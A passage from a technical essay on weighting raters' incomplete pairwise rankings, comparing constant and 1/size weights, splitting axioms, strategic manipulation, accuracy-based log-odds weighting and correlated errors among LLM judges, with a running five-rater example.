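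Equal weights have a serious drawback because raters who report many comparisons can dominate the result, although each rater has only one vote on any given pair.

### What this leaves open for the five raters

The running example has no independent pairs. Raters 1 and 2 ranked all four responses, and a single complete ranking of three or more alternatives rules out independence for every pair. For these five ballots, restricted majoritarianism would permit any result, even d, c, b, a. The stronger principle of following all majorities between groups puts b and c above d, but it does not determine the order of a, b and c, which form a cycle.

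The ranking therefore depends on how the rule weighs the two ballot sizes. Give each comparison from a complete ranking a weight of 1, and each comparison from a one-pair ballot a weight of x. The majorities in the cycle then have these margins:

| Majority | Weight for | Weight against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 + 2x | 1 | 2x |
| b over c | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| c over a | 1 + x | 1 | x |

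If x is less than 2, c over a has the smallest margin, and the result is a, b, c, d. If x is greater than 2, b over c has the smallest margin, and the result is c, a, b, d. At exactly 2, the two rankings tie.

Theorem 5 sets x to 1, which selects the ranking a, b, c, d, but this result depends on how the same weights would treat other ballots. The full theorem isn't needed here, because any x below 1.5 gives the same ranking. x must be below 1.5 if the weight function also has to satisfy the axiom for other groups of five raters on tasks with six or more alternatives. If the function will only be used for four responses, a ballot with an independent pair can contain at most two comparisons. The axiom then places no limit on x, and either ranking is possible.

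## Giving every rater the same total weight

Under constant weights, a rater's total weight grows roughly with the square of the number of alternatives ranked. The peer grader who ranked twenty submissions read about seven times as many as the one who ranked three, but has 63 times as much total weight. This weight is too large even as a measure of effort, because a good sorting method can order twenty items with at most 62 pairwise decisions, which determine all the other comparisons.

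The imbalance matters most when majorities conflict, because long ballots then supply most of the margins that the rule is designed to preserve. Giving each rater a total weight of 1 corrects this. *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight* derives this weighting from a principle about raters who join together, though it could also be defended simply as fair.

### Pacts between raters

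Suppose some council members meet before a vote and find that their opinions concern different questions and don't conflict. They send a messenger to vote for all of them, and the messenger submits their combined list once for each member. The result should arguably be the same as if each member had voted only on their own questions.

This is the splitting axiom. It applies when no two members of the pact report the same pair and their combined ballot contains no cycle. Each member then replaces their own ballot with the combined one, and the result must not change. The axiom has three versions:

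- Single splitting covers pacts in which each member starts with one pair.
- Equal splitting covers pacts in which all members start with ballots of the same size.
- Arbitrary splitting covers pacts between ballots of any sizes.

The number of copies matters. With a single copy, the requirement becomes the principle from the previous section that leads to constant weights.

Another motivation for the axiom is to discourage vote trading. Suppose one rater cares only about a and b, and another only about c and d. Under constant weights, each can gain a second vote on the pair they care about by promising to support the other's preference on the other pair. A rule that satisfies splitting removes the benefit of such deals, at least those the axiom covers.

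### Why single splitting leads to 1/size

Theorem 6 of Terzopoulou and Endriss states that, among the weight rules that output a ranking, only the equal-and-even-weight rule satisfies single splitting.

This rule satisfies the axiom. If k raters report one pair each, each pair has a weight of 1. After the pact, each of the k ballots contains all k pairs and gives each a weight of 1/k, so each pair's total weight is still 1 and no ranking's score changes.

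To show that no other weight rule works, take any ballot size k and k + 1 raters. One rater reports b over a, another reports a over b, and the remaining k − 1 each report one unrelated pair. The votes on a and b balance, so some of the best rankings put a above b and others put b above a. Now everyone except the first rater joins a pact. Their ballots give a over b a total weight of k × w(k), against w(1) for b over a. Both orders must still appear among the best rankings, which requires

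k × w(k) = w(1)

Since k could be any size, w(k) is always w(1)/k. For a pact of three, other weight functions break the tie:

| Weight function | Weight for a over b before the pact | After the pact | Weight for b over a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1/√size | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 1/size | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/size² | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

The pact helps its members on a and b under any weight that falls more slowly than 1/size, and hurts them under any that falls faster.

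The same result holds for equal splitting (Theorem 7). If k raters with s pairs each form a pact, the combined ballot has ks pairs. Each pair then gets a weight of k × 1/(ks) = 1/s, the same as before. No other weight rule satisfies equal splitting, because single splitting is a special case of it.

The result also holds for rules that choose a single winner (Theorem 13) or a set of winners of fixed size (Theorem 17). For a single winner, the same ballots prove this, as long as the unrelated pairs have no alternatives in common. Each alternative that some rater prefers to another starts with a score of w(1), so all of these tie. After the pact, b still scores w(1) and the others score k × w(k), so b ties with them only if w(1) = k × w(k).

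With a single winner, however, 1/size gives an alternative less credit for coming first in a longer ranking. The top alternative in a ranking of k items wins k − 1 of its k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so it gets 2/k of the rater's weight. An essay that comes first among three gets 2/3 of that weight, and one that comes first among twenty gets 1/10. That seems backward, since beating nineteen other essays is a greater achievement than beating two.

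### Pacts that still change the result

No weight rule satisfies arbitrary splitting (Proposition 8). Any rule that did would also satisfy single splitting, so the only candidate is the equal-and-even-weight rule, and a counterexample with three raters rules it out. The first rater reports b over a, the second reports a over b, and the third reports c over d and e over f. The votes on a and b tie at 1 to 1. If the second and third raters form a pact, both report all three of their pairs, and each gives each pair a weight of 1/3. The total weight for a over b falls to 2/3, while b over a still has 1, so b beats a.

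The second rater should have refused the deal. It moved weight from a over b, which fell from 1 to 2/3, to the third rater's pairs, which each rose from 1/2 to 2/3. In general, if k raters form a pact, the combined ballot contains as many pairs as their separate ballots together, and k copies of it give each pair a weight of

k / (total number of pairs) = 1 / (average ballot size in the pact)

A member whose ballot is smaller than average therefore loses weight on their own pairs, and a member with a larger ballot gains weight. A pact changes nothing only when its members' ballots are all the same size.

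The axiom also needs the condition that members report different pairs, and Terzopoulou notes that every weight rule would fail the axiom without it. For example, suppose one rater reports a over b and c over d, another reports a over b and e over f, and a third reports only b over a. Under 1/size, a and b tie. If the first two form a pact, they each submit a combined ballot of three pairs, so the total weight of a over b falls from 1 to 2/3 and b wins. Real raters often judge some of the same pairs, so the axiom protects against fewer deals than the council example suggests.

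### The conflict with majority rule

Restricted majoritarianism requires constant weights, and single splitting requires weights of 1/size. Therefore, by Corollary 18, no weight rule satisfies both the weak form of restricted majoritarianism and any of the three forms of splitting. This holds whether the rule outputs a ranking, a winner or a set of winners.

For rankings, splitting and restricted majoritarianism can conflict with only three raters. The first reports b over a, the second a over b, and the third c over d. The second and third then form a pact and both report a over b and c over d. Splitting requires a and b to remain tied. But a now leads b by 2 to 1 on an independent pair, so restricted majoritarianism requires a to be above b in every best ranking.

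This argument applies to any rule that treats all raters alike and all alternatives alike, whether or not it uses weights, because such a rule cannot favor a or b before the pact. Choosing a rule outside the Kemeny family therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Ranked pairs and Schulze follow the majority on independent pairs, so they must violate single splitting.

Which axiom to give up depends on why the third rater supports a over b. If that rater looked at both alternatives and preferred a, there are two opinions for a and one for b, and calling it a tie discards information. If the rater was only returning a favor, there is still just one opinion on each side. The ballots are identical in the two cases, so no rule that depends only on ballots can handle both cases correctly. Terzopoulou and Endriss mention online recommendation systems as a practical case. A system based on weight rules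 can't both respect the majority of recommenders and remove their incentive to manipulate the result in groups.

### The five raters under 1/size

In the running example, raters 1 and 2 submitted complete rankings of four responses, so each of their comparisons has a weight of 1/6. Raters 3, 4 and 5 reported one comparison each, with a weight of 1. The cycle now looks like this:

| Majority | Weight for | Weight against | Margin | Margin under constant weights |
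|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 13/6 | 1/6 | 2 | 2 |
| b over c | 2/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 2 |
| c over a | 7/6 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |

The weakest majority is now b over c, because all its support comes from the two long ballots. The majority for c over a keeps its margin of 1, since raters 1 and 2 cancel out on that pair and rater 3 decides it alone. Overruling b over c gives the ranking c, a, b, d, with a score of 25/6 out of a possible 30/6. The constant-weight result, a, b, c, d, scores 21/6.

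Response c has moved from third place to first, above b, although no rater preferred c to b. The new order comes from combining rater 3's preference for c over a with the preference of raters 4 and 5 for a over b. This order is fragile, because without rater 3's single comparison the result would be a, b, c, d under both weightings.

The previous section found that the ranking changes once a comparison from a one-pair ballot weighs more than twice as much as one from a complete ranking. With 1/size it weighs six times as much, so the result is c, a, b, d. The milder weighting 1/√size gives the same result, because the factor is still about 2.4. Dividing each comparison's weight by the number of alternatives the rater ranked, four or two, gives a factor of exactly 2 and a tie.

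For tasks with only four responses, splitting limits these weights, although restricted majoritarianism did not. Suppose six raters each report a different one of the six comparisons in the ranking a, b, c, d, and a seventh reports b over a. Then the rankings a, b, c, d and b, a, c, d tie for best. If the first six form a pact, each submits the complete ranking a, b, c, d, and the two rankings still tie only if w(6) is one sixth of w(1).

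Equal splitting gives the same weight using at most four raters at a time. A pact of three one-pair raters against one opponent fixes w(3) at a third of w(1), and a pact of two three-pair raters against one opponent fixes w(6) at half of w(3). So anyone who accepts equal splitting for groups of five raters and tasks with four responses must accept the result c, a, b, d.

### One rater with several accounts

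Splitting protects against several people who submit the same long list. It doesn't protect against one person who divides a long list among several accounts, which pays under 1/size but not under constant weights:

| What happens | Weight of each pair, constant weights | Weight of each pair, 1/size |
|---|---|---|
| Three one-pair raters all submit their combined list | Rises from 1 to 3 | Stays at 1 |
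| One rater divides three pairs among three accounts | Stays at 1 | Rises from 1/3 to 1 |
| One rater submits all three pairs from each of three accounts | Rises from 1 to 3 | Rises from 1/3 to 1 |

The last row shows that constant weights don't stop fake accounts either. A cheater gains nothing by dividing a ballot, but can still submit the same comparisons repeatedly. That repetition leaves evidence, because several accounts submit the same opinions on the same pairs. Under 1/size, a cheater can gain just as much without reporting any pair twice.

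Fake accounts are also far more powerful under 1/size when honest raters submit long ballots. Suppose 100 people rank all twenty submissions and agree that b is better than a. Their combined weight on that pair is 100/190, or about 0.53. One fake account that reports only a over b has a weight of 1, so it would outvote all of them. Under constant weights, the cheater would need 101 accounts to do the same.

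This matters even when nobody cheats. An employer who needs 60 comparisons can give them all to one annotator or divide them equally among three. Under 1/size, each comparison has a weight of 1/60 in the first case and 1/20 in the second, although the work may be equally good. The same thing happens if one annotator does the job in three equal sessions and the software records each session as a new rater. The comparisons then get more weight because of how the work was scheduled, which is little reason to trust them more.

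The choice of weights makes no difference when every rater ranks the same number of items, because all ballots then have the same size. Caragiannis and colleagues study settings in which the organizer assigns every rater the same number of items, as in peer grading for online courses and a 2013 trial of proposal review at the US National Science Foundation. If a rater skips some of the assigned items, however, their ballot is smaller and the choice of weights matters again.

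### Lying by omission and invention

Raters who care about the result may misreport, and the two weightings reward different kinds of misreporting. Suppose there are three responses, rater 1 prefers a to b to c, and two other raters prefer b to a to c. If everyone submits a complete ranking, the result is b, a, c. Under 1/size, rater 1 can instead report only a over b. That comparison then has a weight of 1 against 2/3, and the result becomes a, b, c, which is rater 1's true ranking. Rater 1 loses nothing by leaving out the other comparisons, because the other two raters already put c last. Under constant weights, the same omission would not change the result. Terzopoulou gives a similar example with reviewers who vote on three papers.

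But constant weights can reward invented comparisons. Suppose two raters report only a over b, three report only b over c, and five report only c over a. The majorities form a cycle with margins of 2, 3 and 5, so the rule overrules the weakest, a over b, and returns b, c, a. If the first two raters also claim to prefer c to b, the margin of b over c falls from 3 to 1. The rule then overrules that majority instead and returns c, a, b, which puts a above b as they wanted. Under 1/size, the invented comparison halves the weight of their honest one. The margin of a over b falls to 1 and that of b over c falls only to 2, so the result is still b, c, a.

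Kruger and Terzopoulou (2020), in *Strategic Manipulation with Incomplete Preferences*, study three kinds of lie: omitting comparisons, adding them and reversing them. Their theorems concern positional scoring rules. Under these rules, each ballot gives every alternative points that depend only on its position among the reported comparisons, and the alternative with the highest total wins. The constant-weight rule and the equal-and-even-weight rule are both positional scoring rules when they choose a single winner.

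Such a rule is safe from a given kind of lie only if the lie can never increase an alternative's lead in points over one that the rater likes less. Both weightings fail this test for all three kinds of lie. If a rater's honest ballot contains *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*, either weighting gives *a* and *b* the same number of points from that ballot. Omitting *b* over *c*, reversing it, or adding *a* over *c* gives *a* more points than *b*.

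Omitting comparisons can increase an item's lead by a larger factor under 1/size weights than under constant weights. Under 1/size, a rater who honestly ranks twenty items gives the first a lead of 1/190 over the second. By omitting every comparison that the first item doesn't win, the rater can raise that lead to 1, a factor of 190. With constant weights, the same omissions raise the lead from 1 to 19, a factor of 19.

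Kruger and Terzopoulou did find rules that resist some of these lies, but these rules have serious drawbacks. Cumulative scoring is safe from omission. It gives an alternative 0 points if the ballot ranks nothing below it, and otherwise 1 point plus the points of every alternative the ballot ranks below it. Every omission therefore lowers the score of the alternative that the rater wants to help. However, the top item gets 2 points in a complete ranking of three and 262,144 in a complete ranking of twenty, so long ballots dominate far more than under constant weights. Another rule is safe from both additions and reversals, but it declares all alternatives tied whenever every ballot is complete.

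No useful scoring rule can do much better, because the only one that is safe from both omissions and additions always declares every alternative a winner. So does the only one that is safe from both omissions and reversals. These results assume that any number of raters with the same preferences can lie together, so they also cover one person with several accounts. Kruger and Terzopoulou leave open whether rules outside this family could avoid the problem.

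### Strategic rankings

*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* gives largely negative results on strategyproofness for rules that output a ranking. It assumes complete rankings and calls a rule strategyproof if no rater can submit a false ranking that brings the result closer, in swap distance, to their true one. The main theorem concerns rules that treat all raters alike and follow every unanimous preference. No such rule is strategyproof with at least five alternatives and an even number of raters, or with four alternatives and a number of raters divisible by four.

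The proof began with a computer search. For five alternatives and two raters, the conditions were written as a logical formula with 227,880 variables, and a program showed that no assignment of values satisfies it. A second search covered four alternatives and four raters, and an induction extended both cases to larger numbers. The proof assistant Isabelle then checked the whole argument.

The restriction to certain numbers of raters is partly necessary, because with four alternatives and three or five raters, some rules do meet all the conditions. But a second theorem, also proved with computer help, shows that with four alternatives and at least three raters, no strategyproof rule returns the majority ranking whenever the majorities form one. The Kemeny rule does this, so it isn't strategyproof even for groups as small as the one in the running example.

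In one example, five raters submit the rankings a, b, c, d; c, d, a, b; d, b, a, c; b, c, d, a; and a, d, c, b. The Kemeny ranking is d, a, b, c, which contradicts the fourth rater on four of the six pairs. If that rater swaps b and c on the ballot, three rankings tie for best. One of them is c, d, a, b, which contradicts the rater's true ranking on only three pairs, so the rater benefits from lying if the tie-breaking order favors c. Under constant weights and the same tie-breaking order, the rater could get the same result by simply omitting the preference for b over c.

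Changing the weights cannot solve this problem, because every weight rule is the same as the Kemeny rule when ballots are complete. The possible gains from lying are also large. With m ≥ 4 alternatives, a lie under the Kemeny rule can, in the worst case, multiply the number of pairs on which the result agrees with the rater by a factor between m(m − 1)/2 − m and m(m − 1)/2. For twenty alternatives, that factor is at least 170. This worst case is little evidence of how often a rater could gain, and finding a helpful lie requires good information about the other ballots.

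With three or fewer alternatives, the Kemeny rule with suitable tie-breaking is strategyproof if every rater must submit a complete ranking. Under 1/size weighting, it is no longer strategyproof if raters may leave comparisons out, as shown by the rater who reported only a over b to get the ranking a, b, c.

### When each weighting makes sense

Equal totals are easiest to justify when the raters have a stake in the result and an equal claim to influence it, like the members of a council. Someone who ranks only a few options shouldn't count for less than a colleague who ranks them all. Equal totals also make sense when raters may copy one another's answers or trade votes. They work only if there is a reliable way to check that each ballot comes from a different person, and if raters won't hide some of their opinions to give the others more weight.

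Constant weights are better when each comparison is evidence about a common question and the raters work independently. This describes most paid annotation, where no annotator is entitled to a share of influence over the result and the organizer decides how much each one sees. Constant weights are also safer when one person might hold several accounts, but they only protect against someone dividing a ballot among those accounts.

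Terzopoulou notes that a short ballot may reflect closer reading and a long one more experience, so effort could justify giving more weight to either. How much the weights should change depends on accuracy, which data can help to assess.

Computing the result under both weightings takes little computation, and if the results match, the choice of weighting doesn't matter. For the five raters, the two weightings put different items first, but adding a rater who compares only b with c would give them a best ranking in common. If that rater prefers b, both weightings give a, b, c, d. If the rater prefers c, the ranking c, a, b, d is best under both, although constant weights leave it tied with a, b, c, d.

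## Weighting raters by their accuracy

The arguments for constant weights and for 1/size concern how to treat raters, and they apply even when there is no correct ranking. But when raters judge which of several summaries contains the fewest errors, the summaries have a correct order, and raters sometimes get it wrong. We can then ask which ranking is most likely to be correct given the ballots, and how much to trust each rater.

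### The most likely ranking

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) gives an example with three voters who each independently order a and b correctly with probability 2/3. Two put a first and one puts b first. If a is better, the probability of these votes is (2/3)² × 1/3, or 4/27. If b is better, it is 2/27. So a is twice as likely as b to be better, provided both were equally likely beforehand.

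The calculation is the same for longer rankings. Suppose each of N reported comparisons matches the true ranking with probability p, which is greater than 1/2. If a ranking agrees with A of them, the probability of the ballots under that ranking is

p^A × (1 − p)^(N − A) = (1 − p)^N × (p/(1 − p))^A

The first factor on the right is the same for every ranking, and the second grows with A. The most likely ranking is therefore the one that agrees with the most comparisons. This is the ranking the constant-weight Kemeny rule selects, and it can be found without knowing p.

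The ranking a, b, c, d agrees with 11 of the comparisons from the five raters, and c, a, b, d agrees with 10, so at p = 2/3 the first is twice as likely as the second. But if all 24 rankings were equally probable beforehand, a, b, c, d has only a 23% chance of being correct.

The most likely ranking need not start with the alternative most likely to be best. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, 2012) cites Young's finding that when raters are barely better than chance, the Borda winner is most likely to be best. Similarly, when the five raters have p = 0.6, the most likely ranking is still a, b, c, d, but b is slightly more likely than a to be the best response (33% against 32%), because the other plausible rankings favor b.

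All this assumes that raters' errors are independent. Conitzer (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, reports that without this assumption, every voting rule gives the most likely answer under some model of how voters err. The statistical case for the Kemeny rule therefore depends on how well its error model describes the raters.

### The Mallows model

If errors on different pairs are independent, they can produce a cycle, which a ballot may not contain. The Mallows model avoids this by giving each complete ranking a probability proportional to e^(−βd), where d is its swap distance from the true ranking and β measures how closely raters follow the truth. Procaccia and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure that orders each pair correctly with probability p and starts again whenever the result contains a cycle. The two are related by β = ln(p/(1 − p)).

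With p = 2/3, each additional swap away from the true ranking halves a ranking's probability. With three alternatives, a rater submits the true ranking 38% of the time and its reverse 5% of the time. Raters correctly order alternatives adjacent in the true ranking 67% of the time, and the best and worst alternatives 76% of the time. This is sensible, since larger differences should be easier to see.

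Meilă, Phadnis and colleagues (2012), in *Consensus ranking under the exponential model*, note that the most likely true ranking under this model is the Kemeny ranking for any value of β. They also study a version with a separate parameter for each position, which suits raters who rank the top of the list more carefully. In that version, the most likely ranking can depend on the parameters, so the ordinary Kemeny rule may not find it.

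Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos (2020), in *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings*, extend the Mallows model to raters who each rank only some of the alternatives. If a rater sees a set S, the probability of a ranking of S is

e^(−βd) / Z(|S|, β)

where d counts only the reversed pairs within S. The number Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends on how many alternatives the rater saw but not on their true order, so it cancels when one compares two candidate rankings. Multiplying over all raters leaves e raised to −β times the total number of disagreements, and the ranking with the fewest disagreements is the most likely.

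This is a reason for constant weights that doesn't rely on restricted majoritarianism. It requires equally reliable raters and gaps that carry no information about the true ranking. Fotakis and colleagues also prove that to recover the order of n alternatives with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough to have a number of comparisons per pair on the order of

log(n/ε) / (1 − e^(−β))²

Longer ballots reduce the number of raters needed but not the number of comparisons needed per pair. So under this model, it makes sense for a grader who ranks twenty submissions to have far more total weight than one who ranks three.

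In the model, a rater who sees only the best and worst alternatives is as likely to misorder them as one who sees only two neighbors in the true ranking, which is hard to believe. With three alternatives and p = 2/3, raters put the worst above the best 33% of the time if they see only those two, but 24% of the time if they also see the middle one. Real raters probably find it easy to tell the best from the worst in both cases.

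The pairs a rater skips can also be evidence about the true ranking. Xia and Conitzer (2011), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach towards Aggregating Partial Orders*, study models in which each pair independently yields either a comparison or none. Suppose raters skip half of the pairs that are neighbors in the true ranking and a tenth of all other pairs. A skipped pair is then five times as likely under a ranking that puts the two items next to each other as under one that separates them. Ignoring skipped pairs discards this information. If raters skip every pair at the same rate, the skips cancel out of the likelihood comparison and constant weights are right again.

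### Weights from log-odds

Now let rater i be right with probability pᵢ. Taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum, and the part that depends on the ranking is

Σᵢ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) × (number of rater i's comparisons that the ranking agrees with)

This is a Kemeny score in which each comparison has a weight of log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), the log-odds that the rater is right.

| Accuracy | Weight per comparison | Equivalent number of raters at 0.6 |
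|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 11.3 |

One rater with accuracy 0.8 outweighs three raters with accuracy 0.6, whose weights add up to 1.22, but not four, whose weights add up to 1.62. Both decisions are close. If the more accurate rater prefers a and the three others prefer b, a is better with probability 54%. With four others, b is better with probability 56%.

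Accuracy may depend on how much a rater has to judge. *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, also by Terzopoulou and Endriss, considers the earlier case of one reviewer against two who also assessed a second paper. If people who read one paper are right with probability q and people who read both are right with a lower probability p, the best weights are log(q/(1 − q)) and log(p/(1 − p)), respectively. The best weight therefore depends on ballot size, but only because accuracy does. If p is 0.7, the single reviewer should outweigh the other two only if q is above about 0.84.

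The same formula shows when weighting by 1/size is statistically right. In the running example, this weighting gives a comparison from a one-pair ballot six times the weight of one from a complete ranking. If raters who rank all four responses are right 60% of the time, raters who compare one pair would have to be right 92% of the time to justify that factor. The result changes from a, b, c, d to c, a, b, d once the factor exceeds 2, which would require about 69% accuracy on the short ballots. A gap between 60% and 69% is plausible but would need evidence.

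These weights can also encourage raters to skip questions. Terzopoulou and Endriss show that when raters want the result to match their own opinion and can choose what to answer, honesty is not always their best strategy. Honesty is their best strategy if the organizer assigns the questions and requires answers.

### Accuracy on known answers

The most direct way to estimate accuracy is to include some items with known answers. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, sets the weight of a judge with c correct answers out of n to

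log((c + 1)/(n − c + 1))

The added ones keep small samples from producing extreme weights. Without them, a judge with 5 correct answers out of 5 would get infinite weight. A judge with 80 out of 100 gets a weight of 1.35, close to the 1.39 for a known accuracy of 0.8. With 4 out of 5 the weight is 0.92, and with no test items it is 0.

Judges who are usually wrong get negative weights, so their votes count in reverse. If errors are independent, a judge who is right 30% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time. Reversing votes is risky when there are few test items, because a judge with 9 correct answers out of 20 may be guessing. Even a score of 14 out of 20 is consistent with true accuracies from about 50% to 90%, which correspond to weights from about 0 to 2.2.

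Li tested whether to keep weak judges on four benchmarks of response pairs with known answers, using half the pairs to fit the weights and a further correction to the probabilities. On RewardBench 2, with 174 reward models as judges, the average loss (−log of the probability given to the right answer) was 0.006 with all the judges and 0.013 with only the five most accurate. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 99.4% and 98.7%. Using all the judges also did better on the other three benchmarks, by smaller margins. Keeping the weak judges mainly makes the probabilities better calibrated. Before the correction, dropping them could improve accuracy.

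### Accuracy without known answers

When nobody knows the right answers, one can estimate the raters' accuracy and the ranking together. The simplest method computes a ranking, measures how often each rater agrees with it, converts those rates into weights, and repeats until the result stops changing.

Weighting raters by their accuracy works poorly when raters report few comparisons. In the running example, if we start from the ranking a, b, c, d and apply Li's formula to the agreement counts, rater 1 gets a weight of 1.95, rater 2 gets 0, and raters 4 and 5 get 0.69 each. Rater 3 gets −0.69 because their only comparison, c over a, contradicts the ranking. In the next round, the negative weight turns that comparison into evidence for a over c, and the method returns a, b, c, d without indicating any uncertainty.

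Agreement with the result can be a bad measure of accuracy even when there is plenty of data. Suppose three judges always prefer the longer of two answers, and on 40 of 100 pairs the longer one is worse. Two other judges are right 80% of the time on every kind of pair. The first three win every majority vote, so their estimated accuracy is 100%, although their true accuracy is 60%. The two better judges agree with the majority on about 56 pairs, so they appear barely better than chance. Repeating the process makes this worse.

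Despite this danger, recent studies report gains from joint estimation. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model with a number γ for each judge:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Here sᵢ is the score of alternative i. A judge with a large γ reliably detects small differences in score, while one with γ near 0 is close to guessing. For 20 models from Chatbot Arena, this method produced a ranking whose rank correlation with one based on human votes was 0.9955, compared with 0.9699 for equal weights.

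In a pool of six weak judges and two strong ones, the rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.92. This second result is weaker evidence because Xu and colleagues measured it against their own method's ranking on the full data rather than against human judgments. They also warn that γ measures how well a judge distinguishes alternatives along the fitted ranking, not whether the judge is objectively correct.

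*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar model to the probabilities that eight small language models gave when comparing summaries. On SummEval (100 articles with 16 summaries each), the model raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.494 with equal weights to 0.505. Crowd-BT, an older method that treats each rater as a mixture of a skilled rater and a random one, reached 0.484. The best single judge reached 0.504, so weighting mainly helped because it roughly matched that judge without needing human scores to identify it.

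The weights correlated more strongly with the judges' consistency, measured by freedom from cycles (0.90), than with their quality, measured by agreement with human scores (0.72). Consistency is a useful clue to quality, because a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must be wrong about at least one pair. But a judge who always prefers longer summaries may have no cycles. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without known answers, their method cannot tell a consistent, biased majority from a correct one.

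Weights can also come from a judge's own confidence. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a language model on rewards from two judges, giving more weight to the judge whose probabilities were more concentrated on one rating. The model scored 0.330 on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, against 0.339 when trained with the better judge alone. When training also ignored responses on which the judges strongly disagreed, the score rose to 0.364. On a science test with known answers, this combined method had a smaller advantage over the better judge alone, 0.412 against 0.406.

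### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding log-odds weights is correct only if the raters' errors are independent. If four raters with accuracy 0.6 always give the same answer, they provide only as much evidence as one of them. Their combined weight should then be 0.41 instead of 1.62, so the rater with accuracy 0.8 should outweigh them.

Language models often resemble such copies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are correlated across models, and more strongly among accurate models and models that share a developer or base architecture. Reward models trained on the same preference data probably share mistakes too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automated judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

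A common way to measure the problem is the effective number of votes,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data and measured ρ at 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. At that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would provide fewer than 2.8. The average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a judge from a new family adds more than another from the same one. Similarly, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found about 2.2 effective votes among nine judges.

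Asking one model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the correlation between repeated votes was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models.

Whether a panel is worth using depends on how much better its best member is than the rest. The panel in SynthAVE beat every individual judge. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

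Correlated errors also undermine the estimates of accuracy. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that methods for estimating accuracy without known answers typically assume that errors are independent, and fail when models share errors. An analyst can reduce this problem by giving each model family one combined vote, but a bias common to all the families will remain, and only labels from outside the panel can reveal it.

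### When raters disagree about values

If two raters disagree because one wants short answers and the other wants thorough ones, neither is wrong and there is no accuracy to estimate, but the formulas still produce a number. Although Xu and colleagues distinguish reliability from differences in taste and model only reliability, a low γ can come from either low reliability or different taste. Because γ must be positive, a judge whose preferences exactly reverse the fitted ranking gets a value near 0, as a guessing judge would.

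Asking raters the same questions again helps to distinguish unusual values from guessing, because raters with unusual values will repeat their answers and those who guess will not. If the disagreement is clearly about values, down-weighting the minority penalizes people for disagreeing, so a rule that shares influence in proportion to group size is easier to defend.

Weights based on identity can also overrule a majority on an independent pair. If the rater with accuracy 0.8 puts a above b and the three with accuracy 0.6 put b above a, the weighted result ranks a above b, which violates restricted majoritarianism. On a factual question, that ranking can be the better guess, but only if the estimated accuracies are right. If the first rater's true accuracy is below about 0.77, the majority is more likely to be correct, and distinguishing 0.77 from 0.8 takes roughly 800 test items.

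## Choosing a ranking, a winner or a shortlist, and computing it

After choosing the weights, an analyst must still decide what the rule should return. If only the best response is needed, the analyst could compute a full ranking and take its first item, or apply the weight rule for a single winner, but these two approaches can give different answers.

Suppose three raters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. Majorities of 3 to 2 prefer a to b and a to c, so a is the Condorcet winner and the Kemeny ranking is a, b, c. The weight rule for a single winner chooses b instead, because it scores each alternative by the total weight of the comparisons that alternative wins. With w = 1, a scores 6 by winning two comparisons on each of the first three ballots. The score for b is 7, from one win on each of those three ballots and two on each of the other two, and the score for c is 2.

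On complete rankings, these scores are the Borda scores. *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight* points out that, in that case, every weight rule for a single winner chooses the Borda winner and every weight rule for rankings is the Kemeny rule. So asking for a winner instead of a ranking changes the rule even if the weights stay the same.

One reason to choose b is that no rater put it last, while two of the five put a last. But b wins only because c is on the list. Without c, a wins by 3 to 2. A team that wants the Condorcet winner whenever there is one can look for it in the pairwise counts. If one exists, the constant-weight ranking always puts it first, so the team doesn't need to compute the rest of the ranking.

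### Winners and shortlists from partial ballots

When a rater ranks only some of the alternatives, the constant-weight winner rule gives an item one point for each item the rater ranked below it. Terzopoulou and Endriss call this shortsighted Borda. In a ranking of k items, the first gets k − 1 points, the second gets k − 2, and the last gets none, the same as an unranked item. Another version, optimistic Borda, gives the first item k points and the last item 1, so it treats unranked items as worse than ranked ones. If one rater ranks a, b, c and another ranks c, d, shortsighted Borda chooses a with 2 points, while under optimistic Borda a and c tie with 3 points each.

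Neither version corrects for how often raters saw an item. With shortsighted Borda, an item that wins 10 of its 20 comparisons beats one that wins all 5 of its comparisons. The ranking rule is less vulnerable to this, because 10 wins and 10 losses against the same opponent give a margin of zero.

For a shortlist of k, the weight rule chooses the set whose members win the most weight in comparisons against alternatives outside the set. On complete rankings, this gives the k alternatives with the highest Borda scores. On partial ballots it need not give the k highest individual scores, as the five raters from the earlier sections show:

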